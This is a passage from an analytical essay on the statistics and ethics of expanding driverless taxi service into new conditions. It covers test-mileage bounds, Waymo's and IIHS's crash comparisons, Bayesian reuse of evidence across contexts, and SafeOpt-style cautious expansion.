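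I am wary of any calculation in which a gain of two weeks can justify so much harm. The result depends almost entirely on how much sooner the mature fleet arrives, which users of the model have to estimate themselves. A developer could probably gain the two weeks less harmfully, for example by hiring more safety drivers. To defend the early deaths, the developer would have to show that the system learned something from driverless service that it could not have learned with safety drivers at the wheel.

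Harm from early expansion can also delay the mature fleet. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". In an interview reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, Groves said an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". If early expansion would bring the mature fleet forward by one year without a backlash but delay it by 20 years with one, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a backlash is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Kalra concluded that the right moment was probably somewhere between when cars are slightly better than average and when they are nearly perfect.

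### The people who bear the risk

A total of lives saved and lost also doesn't show who is hurt. Cyclists in the first snowy city face the dangers of a system that is still learning, while many of the people it may save live elsewhere or have not been born. The cyclists never agreed to the risk, and they benefit little if engineers learn from their injuries to make the taxi safe for the next city.

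Supporters reasonably answer that cyclists never agreed to share the road with human drivers either. Society lets inexperienced teenagers drive, although they crash more often, because they can become good drivers only by driving. Kalra made the same comparison in the interview, saying "they need to be on the road to become good drivers". If the authorities delay a safer taxi, they are also choosing whom to expose to danger, and people hit by human drivers have no more say in that choice than people hit by automated cars.

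The answer works if the taxi is in fact safer for the people around it. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) conclude that the ethical case for driverless vehicles could eventually count against human driving. But their argument applies only once the vehicles pose a lower risk to other people than human drivers do, so it does not excuse a company that does not yet know whether its vehicles meet that condition.

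The comparison with a teenage driver is also limited. A new driver has usually practised for months with an adult in the car, while a company can put hundreds of cars with the same weakness on the road within a few weeks. The comparison would fit better if the company began in each new condition with a few cars and someone aboard, as Tesla did in Austin in 2025. It fits less well with the opening of 275 square miles of San Antonio without monitors, unless the city contained nothing new for the software.

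### Public trust

A company that expands too early may also harm its competitors, because the public may not distinguish one driverless car from another. The company suffers only part of the harm from a backlash, so it has too little reason to avoid one. This supports outside control even if all that matters is lives saved over the long run.

The evidence for a backlash that stops the whole industry is mixed. California banned Waymo from motorways after incidents that, by the company's account, had injured nobody, so regulators do not always wait for casualties. But the ban covered one company and one type of road, and Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets. Tesla launched in San Antonio two days before the ban and brought the Cybercab to Dallas within about a week after it. A limited reaction like this does far less harm than Groves' 20 years.

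Groves suggested preparing the public for deaths before the first cars arrive. People who expect occasional crashes, and know how the crash rate compares with that of human drivers, may be less likely to demand a halt after the first one. This only works if they believe the company's figures, which is harder when the company reports no injuries but a federal record shows that someone was in hospital.

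## How much safety test miles can prove

People who want proof of safety before an expansion and people who would expand first disagree about whether test driving can provide that proof. Suppose the desert taxi company sends a test fleet to the northern city, and the cars drive n miles on snow without a crash. A dangerous car can also avoid crashing for a while by luck, so the evidence gets stronger as n grows.

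### What a clean record rules out

Let r be the car's true crash rate per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To claim 95% confidence, a tester finds the crash rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the tester can conclude that

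r < 3/n.

The same rule works for injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock applied it to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. Cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and ordinary crashes happen far more often, so a clean record becomes informative after far fewer miles.

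| Miles without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out (per million miles) | Human rate at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Above 120 | None |
| 1.6 million | Above 1.9 | Reported crashes |
| 3.9 million | Above 0.77 | Reported injuries |
| 275 million | Above 0.011 | Deaths |

These are minimum distances because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

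Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If h is the human death rate per mile and c is the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

n = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − c))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. A car that is 20% safer would need about 11 billion miles, or 5 billion if the tester accepts a 50% chance of missing the advantage. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra's later model with Groves supported introducing cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver. By this formula, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles, so no test fleet could show that a car had reached that threshold.

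### What California's minimum can catch

A crash-free run of California's 25,000 test miles for an expansion rules out only rates above 120 crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers in four American cities had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. A car that crashed ten times as often as those drivers would still have a 37% chance of completing the 25,000 miles without a crash.

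The bound is even looser for the new part of the domain. If only 1,000 of the miles are on snow, a crash-free record rules out only rates above 3,000 crashes per million snowy miles. A safety driver also prevents some crashes during testing, so officials who count only crashes will overestimate the car's safety.

The requirement does catch very bad systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a car would crash about 75 times in 25,000 miles. Most systems that a company seriously proposes for public service will be much better, and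 the safety case has to supply nearly all the evidence for them.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo had enough driverless miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal regulators require. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

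Over 271 million miles, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction varied by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
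| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions happen about half as often per mile with Waymo's cars as with human drivers, but they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. A list of crashes alone could therefore make them look like a problem with the cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes the related point that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total when its rate falls faster than the overall rate. Teoh and colleagues also found that the Waymo car was usually the one in front. It ran into another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into it 40% less often, though that reduction could be due to chance.

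Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes is unlikely to be luck. Waymo had about 183 such crashes, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the estimated reduction of 95% is based on only three crashes, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Both intervals assume the human benchmark is exactly right, and errors in it may matter more than chance.

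In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 510 and the reduction would be 74%. The choice of comparison area has a larger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's adjustment for busy districts is reasonable because its taxis drive there, but much of the advantage it reports in San Francisco depends on that adjustment.

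The IIHS study is therefore a useful check. Three researchers read the federal reports for 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, even with the lower human benchmark. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But Waymo had a similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of its advantage.

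A fleet's early safety record in a new city can differ quite a bit from its later one. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 3% more often than human drivers in Austin, but that was based on only two crashes in roughly half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been almost 90% below the human rate or nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate there was 84% below its human benchmark.

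### Deaths, motorways and snow

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo has had about three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and it does not report separately how many were fatal.

How much the miles can prove also depends on the benchmark. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely rule out a death rate above the human one. The data in the IIHS study give a human rate of about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or six over the same distance. By that benchmark, one fatal crash would be good evidence of an advantage, because a fleet at the human rate would have only about a 2% chance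 of having one or none. Three fatal crashes would be weaker evidence, because the chance of having three or fewer would be 15%.

The total also combines many releases of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among them would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. But human drivers would have about one serious crash in five million miles, so a new release that was only as safe as human drivers would have a 35% chance of driving that far without one. The combined record shows that Waymo's releases have been good on average, which is weak evidence about a release that has just changed how the cars brake.

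Waymo has one of the best-documented safety records in the industry, but it publishes no separate crash rate for motorways, where it has carried passengers, because it has driven only "limited miles" on them. The IIHS study contains no driverless motorway miles either, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in its data happened on motorways. A crash rate would not have revealed the construction-zone problem that led California to ban Waymo from motorways, since the company said those encounters involved no collisions.

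The five areas in Waymo's comparison get little snow, so the comparison doesn't cover snow driving by either Waymo's vehicles or humans. Waymo has separately reported tens of thousands of miles driven in snow, but 50,000 such miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles. The human crash rate per snowy mile would also be hard to calculate, because Waymo's traffic data are annual averages that don't separate out miles driven in snow. The same limitation prevents Waymo from adjusting for the time of day.

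Driving can still provide part of the proof if the car is much safer than human drivers. If a taxi's injury rate in a new condition were 80% below a human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, driving 1.7 million miles in that condition would give about an 87% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the taxi's rate is lower. A commercial fleet can drive that far in an ordinary new city within weeks or months. A small test fleet that can count only miles driven on snow would need many winters.

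Outsiders can make these calculations only if companies publish their mileage, and federal rules do not require them to. IIHS president David Harkey warned in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Counting near misses

Counting near misses, which Waymo also uses to predict its crash rate, can enlarge a small sample. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulation added another 29. The margin of error on a rate is about 46% either way with 18 events and about 29% with 47.

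The gain is real only if the simulated endings are right, including how other road users would have reacted.

Some developers may instead count near misses and assume that a fixed share of them turn into crashes, but that share can change with conditions. If one hard-braking event in 1,000 ends in a crash on dry roads but one in 200 does on ice, a company that uses the dry-road share will predict a fifth of the true crash rate on ice. The assumption is therefore least reliable in new conditions, where the company most needs the extra data.

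The records also have to distinguish kinds of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule the car's planned movement. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor whose log records only the total of four mistakes cannot tell how many could have killed someone. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

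### Scenario tests and simulation

Engineers can also create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo collects such scenarios from human crashes, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the operating domain. Engineers stage some of them on a test track and use the sensor recordings to build simulations, which they can rerun with each new release. They also use track runs to check whether the simulator predicted the car's behaviour correctly. The whole evaluation takes several weeks.

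The score cannot replace a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The score also depends on whether the collection contains the situations that will hurt people. A collection based on desert cities might include hundreds of drivers running red lights but no car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

Engineers can estimate a crash rate from simulations if they know how often each scenario occurs. Suppose the taxi meets an icy bend once every 100,000 miles, or ten times per million, and crashes in 2% of simulated attempts at it. Icy bends then add 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 crashes per million miles. A few thousand simulated attempts can measure the 2% fairly well, whereas a test fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to meet the bend as often. But if the taxi would meet an icy bend once every 10,000 miles in the northern city, the true crash figure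 is ten times higher, and more simulations of the bend would not reveal the mistake.

A large simulation can also seem more accurate than it is. A company that simulated a billion snowy miles and found six crashes per million would have about 6,000 crashes and a sampling error below 3%. But if the simulator overestimated the tyres' grip, simulating more miles would not correct that error.

Simulation is therefore better at revealing that a system is unsafe than at proving it safe. Liu and colleagues discovered several situations that were dangerous for Autoware. Engineers can replay such a failure on a track to see whether it also happens outside the simulator. But when a simulation produces no failures, it may have left out whatever would have caused one.

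Favourable simulations are still some evidence of safety when engineers have checked the simulator against similar real driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver in turn. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Waymo could not have obtained this evidence about deaths from its mileage, but the simulations covered only the kinds of crash that people have in Chandler, not new kinds that only an automated car would cause.

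Engineers would need real measurements of grip, sensor icing and other drivers' behaviour in snow before they could check a simulator. Simulation can make a limited number of snowy miles far more informative, but it cannot replace them all. Researchers have also not settled how much testing is enough. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and colleagues that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and judging how faithful a simulator is.

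### When the required reliability is very high

This difficulty predates driverless cars. In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some software must be so reliable that nobody could test it long enough to show that it is. A common aviation target allows one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show that a system meets this target, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

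A related calculation shows how little a clean record says about the distant future. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After n miles without a failure, the chance that the next m miles will also be free of failures is

n / (n + m).

After 25,000 clean miles, the assessor should expect another 25,000 clean miles with a probability of only 50%.

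*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts the argument that testing alone is insufficient and examines ways to combine it with other evidence. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts with what an assessor can justifiably believe about a system based on its design and earlier checks. It then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with that belief and the test results.

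The number of test miles needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. Suppose, as a simplification, that a car either almost never kills anyone or is as deadly as human drivers. If the assessor considers these possibilities equally likely, the car needs about 270 million miles without a death to raise confidence in its safety to 95%. If the assessor starts out 90% confident, it needs only about 69 million, but most of the final confidence then comes from the initial 90%, which must itself be justified. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls how to support sufficiently strong beliefs "an unsolved problem". A good record in other conditions could support them only to the extent that it carries over to the new conditions.

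Later work also relaxed the assumption that every mile is an independent test. Ten cars circling the same snowy block all week provide much less evidence than ten cars on different streets in different storms. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor's confidence in the system is below a certain level before testing begins, even favourable results eventually reduce it. In some cases a perfect record is less reassuring than one with a few failures, probably because a long run without failures may mean only that the tests were too similar.

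A more practical response is to predict safety over a shorter period. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands in stages and uses each safe stage to justify a longer one. Under the simple formula above, each new stage has a 95% chance of being clean if it is one nineteenth of the distance already driven. That is about 1,300 miles after 25,000 clean miles, and about 53,000 after a million. The company can then limit the crash risk at each stage long before it can show that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

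## Whether evidence from old conditions supports new ones

Suppose the desert taxi has driven ten million miles on dry streets without a serious crash, and one thousand on snow. The company has most of the proof it needs for the northern city if the dry miles count as evidence there, and almost none if they don't count at all.

Adding all the company's miles together assumes that the taxi crashes equally often in both places. Under that assumption, ten million miles without a serious crash rule out rates above 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, by the 3/n rule. But if the taxi cannot steer on ice, the dry miles do not reveal the problem, and the total looks just as reassuring as it would for a car that handles ice well.

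The opposite policy discards all the old evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this by accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They object that a small change can make a reliable system much worse but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Under a literal reading of the standard, a taxi would lose its whole record when it entered the next suburb, and again when the company updated its software. Many of a taxi's miles in dry weather also provide evidence about behaviour that snow hardly affects, such as giving way to a cyclist who has priority.

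Past evidence should therefore count in part, and the difficulty is to decide how much.

### Putting a number on "no worse"

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the partial credit to give evidence from old conditions. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied a similar problem, in which a new program, which its makers believe is better, replaces an old one.

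In the 2026 example, a vehicle with unchanged software drives in one city, first in winter and then in summer. Its driving consists of scenarios, short sequences of traffic events. Let X_A be the unknown probability that the vehicle fails in a randomly drawn winter scenario, and X_B the same probability for summer. The assessor wants to show that X_B is no higher than a limit p, and states some beliefs before testing.

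| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Highest acceptable probability of failure per scenario | 1 in 1,000 |
| ε | A stricter target | 1 in 10,000 |
| θ | Confidence that X_A meets the stricter target, and the same confidence for X_B | 80% |
| φ | Confidence that summer is no worse than winter, so that X_B ≤ X_A | 90% |

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every combination of X_A and X_B. The beliefs in the table fit infinitely many priors, and an assessor who picked one would be adding assumptions that nobody had justified. The conservative method considers them all. It updates each prior with n_A clean winter scenarios and n_B clean summer ones, and keeps the lowest result:

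C = lowest value of Pr(X_B ≤ p, given n_A and n_B) over all priors that fit.

With 200 clean summer scenarios, the published confidence is 0.844 with no winter scenarios and about 0.899 with 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so a scenario from the old winter conditions is worth roughly an eighth of a new summer one.

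The calculation below illustrates the worst case with a prior that allows only four possibilities. After the tests, the weight of each possibility is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of 1,200 clean scenarios if that possibility is true, (1 − X_A)¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − X_B)²⁰⁰.

| Prior probability | X_A (winter) | X_B (summer) | Weight after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.621 |
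| 0.1 | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 0 |

This prior fits every belief in the first table. Only the first and last rows meet the limit in summer, so the confidence after testing is 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030), or about 0.847. The published figure of 0.899 therefore seems too high, because a worst case cannot be better than any of the cases it covers. A formula that Salako and colleagues derived for the same beliefs also gives 0.847. Without any winter scenarios, the worst case is 0.827, so a thousand of them add about two percentage points instead of five and a half. The method is still sound, but old evidence adds less confidence in this example than it does in the published figures.

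The main difficulty is the second row, which describes a vehicle that never fails in winter but fails too often in summer. Winter driving cannot rule this out, and each winter scenario without a failure makes it slightly more plausible compared with the first row. If the winter record grows long enough, confidence in the vehicle's summer safety begins to fall.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) avoid this odd result in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* by asking for a stronger belief. The assessor must be confident, with probability φ, that the new situation is no worse however safe the old one was. An engineer might justify this for a car that has gained an independent emergency-braking monitor, because the monitor should prevent some crashes and cause hardly any. More old evidence then no longer reduces confidence. As n_A grows without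 limit, the worst case approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where n is the number of clean scenarios in the new situation. With no new scenarios, this is simply φ. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new conditions are no worse can never reach 95% confidence from old evidence alone, even after a billion miles. With the values in the example and 200 new scenarios, the ceiling is about 91.5%.

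Small doubts about whether new conditions are similar to old ones can also make a great deal of driving necessary. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a company whose car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which gives 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers there. The company wants the same confidence about the car's safety in City B.

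| Confidence that City B is no worse (φ) | Death-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt that the car is as safe in City B as in City A adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the car needs far more miles in City B than it needed in City A. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers in City A, but believes only that it is probably no worse in City B. An assessor who could justify the same initial confidence for City B would do better to ignore the evidence from City A and start afresh.

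### From easier to harder conditions

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give an example of expanding from winter to summer. Scenarios with rain, darkness, dense traffic or similar difficulties make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, so it is reasonable to believe that summer is no worse. Expansion usually goes from easier to harder conditions, where the belief that the new conditions are no worse is hardest to defend.

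The overall crash rate depends on how often the car meets each kind of condition. Salako and colleagues use this to justify "stress tests", which contain more difficult cases than normal operation does. If the system's failure rate in each kind of case stays the same and the difficult kinds become rarer, the overall rate must fall. The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for the desert taxi, because snow would make up far more of its miles in the northern city. An honest assessor would then set φ close to zero. In the calculation for City A and City B, the worst-case confidence is zero once φ is 10% or less, however far the car has driven in City A.

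A developer can sometimes test in harder conditions than those it wants to enter and use the results to support operating in the easier ones. Waymo's tests in Michigan's Upper Peninsula could support driving in light snow in Denver, if the Michigan snow was worse. But Salako and colleagues add that each kind of case must be equally dangerous in both places, so that only the frequencies differ. A rural road in Michigan may have deeper snow than central Denver but hardly any pedestrians, so driving there is not a harder test of how well a car avoids people on snow.

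The value of φ also needs a source. The 2026 example sets it at 90% and cites the drop from 14% to 9% in adverse scenarios, but no formula connects those percentages with 90%. Another assessor could choose 75% from the same weather statistics. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors hope eventually to base φ on a measure from *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), which compares how often weather, road types and other features occur in a set of scenarios and in the place where the car will drive. The measure is an interval, not a single number, because engineers can only estimate the real frequencies from limited data. Using it would make φ less arbitrary, but it measures how similar two sets of conditions are, and a small difference in conditions can still make a large difference to safety.

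### Expanding in small steps

Researchers who design learning algorithms for robots and medical devices face the same problem on a smaller scale. A common solution is the SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help injured patients recover. Doctors want to find the most helpful setting, but some settings are painful, so the algorithm must infer that a setting is safe before trying it.

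SafeOpt starts with at least one safe setting. It admits a new setting x′ only if, for some setting x that it has already accepted as safe,

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here h is the lowest acceptable safety score. The algorithm has only noisy measurements of the score at x, so it uses l(x), the lower end of a confidence interval. The distance between the two settings is d(x, x′), and the Lipschitz constant L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. The left-hand side is therefore the worst score x′ could have if l(x) and L are right.

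Suppose the desert taxi has tested its driving on light snow at 40 km/h, and the lower bound on its score there is 0.6 above the threshold. Suppose also that h is 0, so the whole 0.6 is a safety margin. If the company assumes L is 0.03 per km/h, the worst possible score at 60 km/h is 0.6 − 0.03 × 20 = 0, and the rule just barely allows 60 km/h. But if the true L is 0.05, the margin could be gone at 52 km/h, since 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. The company would then have certified speeds between 52 and 60 km/h that may be unsafe, even though all its measurements at 40 km/h were correct.

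The safe set grows in rounds. If tests at 60 km/h gave a lower bound of 0.3, the rule with L = 0.03 would admit speeds up to 70 km/h. The set stops growing when no tested setting has enough margin to reach a new one. SafeOpt may then miss safe settings that lie beyond an unsafe gap. For example, if the taxi could drive safely on dry roads and on packed snow but not on the slush between them, the algorithm would stop at the slush.

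A limit on the rate of change also rules out sudden jumps, which real roads have. A wet street at 1°C and the same street at −1°C differ by only 2°C, but the second may be covered in ice. An engineer could choose an L high enough to allow for that, but such a cautious value would permit almost no expansion. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the same point about worst-case values of L in general.

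Engineers also cannot safely measure L as they go, because estimating how steeply safety declines requires measurements at several settings, and those settings must already be safe (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*). The taxi company would have to learn how quickly the car loses control above 40 km/h before it was allowed to drive that fast.

The same researchers tested what happens when SafeOpt's users rely on rules of thumb. They generated a function with a known shape, ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times, and set the confidence intervals to two standard deviations each way, as some practitioners do. The algorithm tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. It never did so with intervals that the theory supports, but these depend on a measure of the function's complexity that engineers cannot determine in practice. When the researchers set that measure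 too low, 1,338 runs were unsafe.

Their alternative, LoSBO, determines which settings are safe using only L and a limit on the measurement error. If both are correct, it never tries an unsafe setting. This is an improvement because an engineer can at least discuss how fast safety might decline with speed. However, Fiedler and colleagues could calculate L and add 10% in their SafeOpt runs because they had generated the function themselves, and nobody has such a function for a taxi on snow.

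Some versions drop L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes a small flying robot and accepts any setting predicted to be very likely to score above the threshold. The prediction still depends on how smooth the score is assumed to be in the statistical model, so the assumption about similarity remains but is harder to see.

### Optimistic goals and cautious steps

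SafeOpt's rule is pessimistic because it relies on the lower end of the interval. An older algorithm, GP-UCB, tries the setting with the highest plausible score. Suppose a model puts the taxi's score at 80 km/h between −0.3 and 0.5. GP-UCB may choose 80 because the score could be 0.5, while a pessimistic rule would exclude it because the score could be −0.3. GP-UCB is a good way to find the best setting when failures do little harm, but Sui and colleagues found that it tried unsafe settings in their experiments. A company that expands first takes a similar risk, though it may limit the possible harm by starting with a few cars.

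Optimism is less dangerous when it only guides the choice of the next test. SafeOpt uses the upper end of the interval this way. It tests safe settings where a good result could allow new settings, or the safe settings that look most promising. For example, it may test 60 km/h because a good result there could allow 70, but it will not try 70 until the lower bound allows it.

Later methods use the goal to reduce exploration. In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed an add-on for algorithms that have no safety guarantee. The algorithm suggests a setting, and the add-on first learns whether it is safe, exploring only as much as that requires. *Transductive Active Learning* likewise expands only towards settings that might be the best, whereas SafeOpt expands in every direction. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the idea to moving systems, which must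 be able to reach a test point and return from it. It shows that tests near the edge of the safe set are enough to explore everything the system can safely reach.

A taxi company could work in the same way. It could aim to drive in the northern city in January and order its tests accordingly. If the service will use only city streets, the company does not need to study snow on motorways. But each test would start in conditions where the evidence already supports driving, with a safety driver for any step beyond them.

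*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) sketches a version for roads. Engineers divide the operating domain into many small domains, each with its own restrictions. A car might at first keep below 20 km/h in a wide range of situations, since it can stop quickly at that speed and is less likely to kill a pedestrian. Engineers relax the limits on each small domain as they validate it. The car also uses what it can infer about its surroundings. In freezing weather after rain, it assumes there are patches of ice even if its sensors have found none, and that a bridge will freeze before the road on either side. The paper leaves the full mathematics of moving between these domains to later work.

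Stating φ or L replaces a vague claim of similarity with a number that someone can challenge. An official has little to examine in a company's claim that Denver is "much like" Phoenix. If the company instead says that φ is 90%, or that safety falls by at most 0.03 for each extra km/h, the official can ask where the number came from and what would follow if the true value were worse.

φ rests on the belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, so it suits a move to an easier or similar domain. L allows for conditions that are worse by up to a stated amount, so it suits most expansions better. But L requires a sensible measure of distance, which exists for speed and hardly exists for "more like Denver". If an assessor sets φ at 90%, the calculation includes a 10% chance that the belief is wrong, whereas SafeOpt treats L as certain.

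### What crash records show about new cities

Waymo has entered enough cities to provide some field evidence. It told California regulators that experience had shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments". In the same sentence, it promised a "thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area, so even Waymo does not treat transfer as a substitute for local testing.

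Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, looked at transfer from the point of view of an insurer, who has to set a price for a new city before autonomous taxis have any record there. Jang counted 648 crashes of Waymo cars reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026 and divided the total by estimated mileage.

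| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 |

A single crash rate for all cities predicts crashes in individual cities poorly. The three cities other than Phoenix together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, more than two and a half times the actual number. The combined rate for the three cities other than Austin predicts 38 crashes in Austin, about half the actual number.

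The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Jang had no city-level mileage for this period, and so divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo miles up to December 2025. This method assigns too few miles to cities where the fleet has recently grown. By Waymo's figures, its cars had driven about 11 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025 and 21 million by June 2026, so Jang's estimate of 7.3 million for the eleven months is almost certainly too low and Austin's crash rate too high. The rate for Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest, is probably too low because the method assigns it too many miles.

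The counts also include crashes that other people caused, and insurance claims against Waymo are about a tenth as frequent. A taxi in San Francisco may crash more often than one in Phoenix because the streets are busier, so when deciding whether to expand, it is more useful to know whether the taxi keeps its advantage over local human drivers. The evidence for Waymo is better on this question, because its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers was about as large in Austin as across all its areas. This supports the claim that the system transfers well, at least between warm cities that people also find manageable to drive in.

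Insurers have long had a compromise between full reuse and none. They combine a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate.

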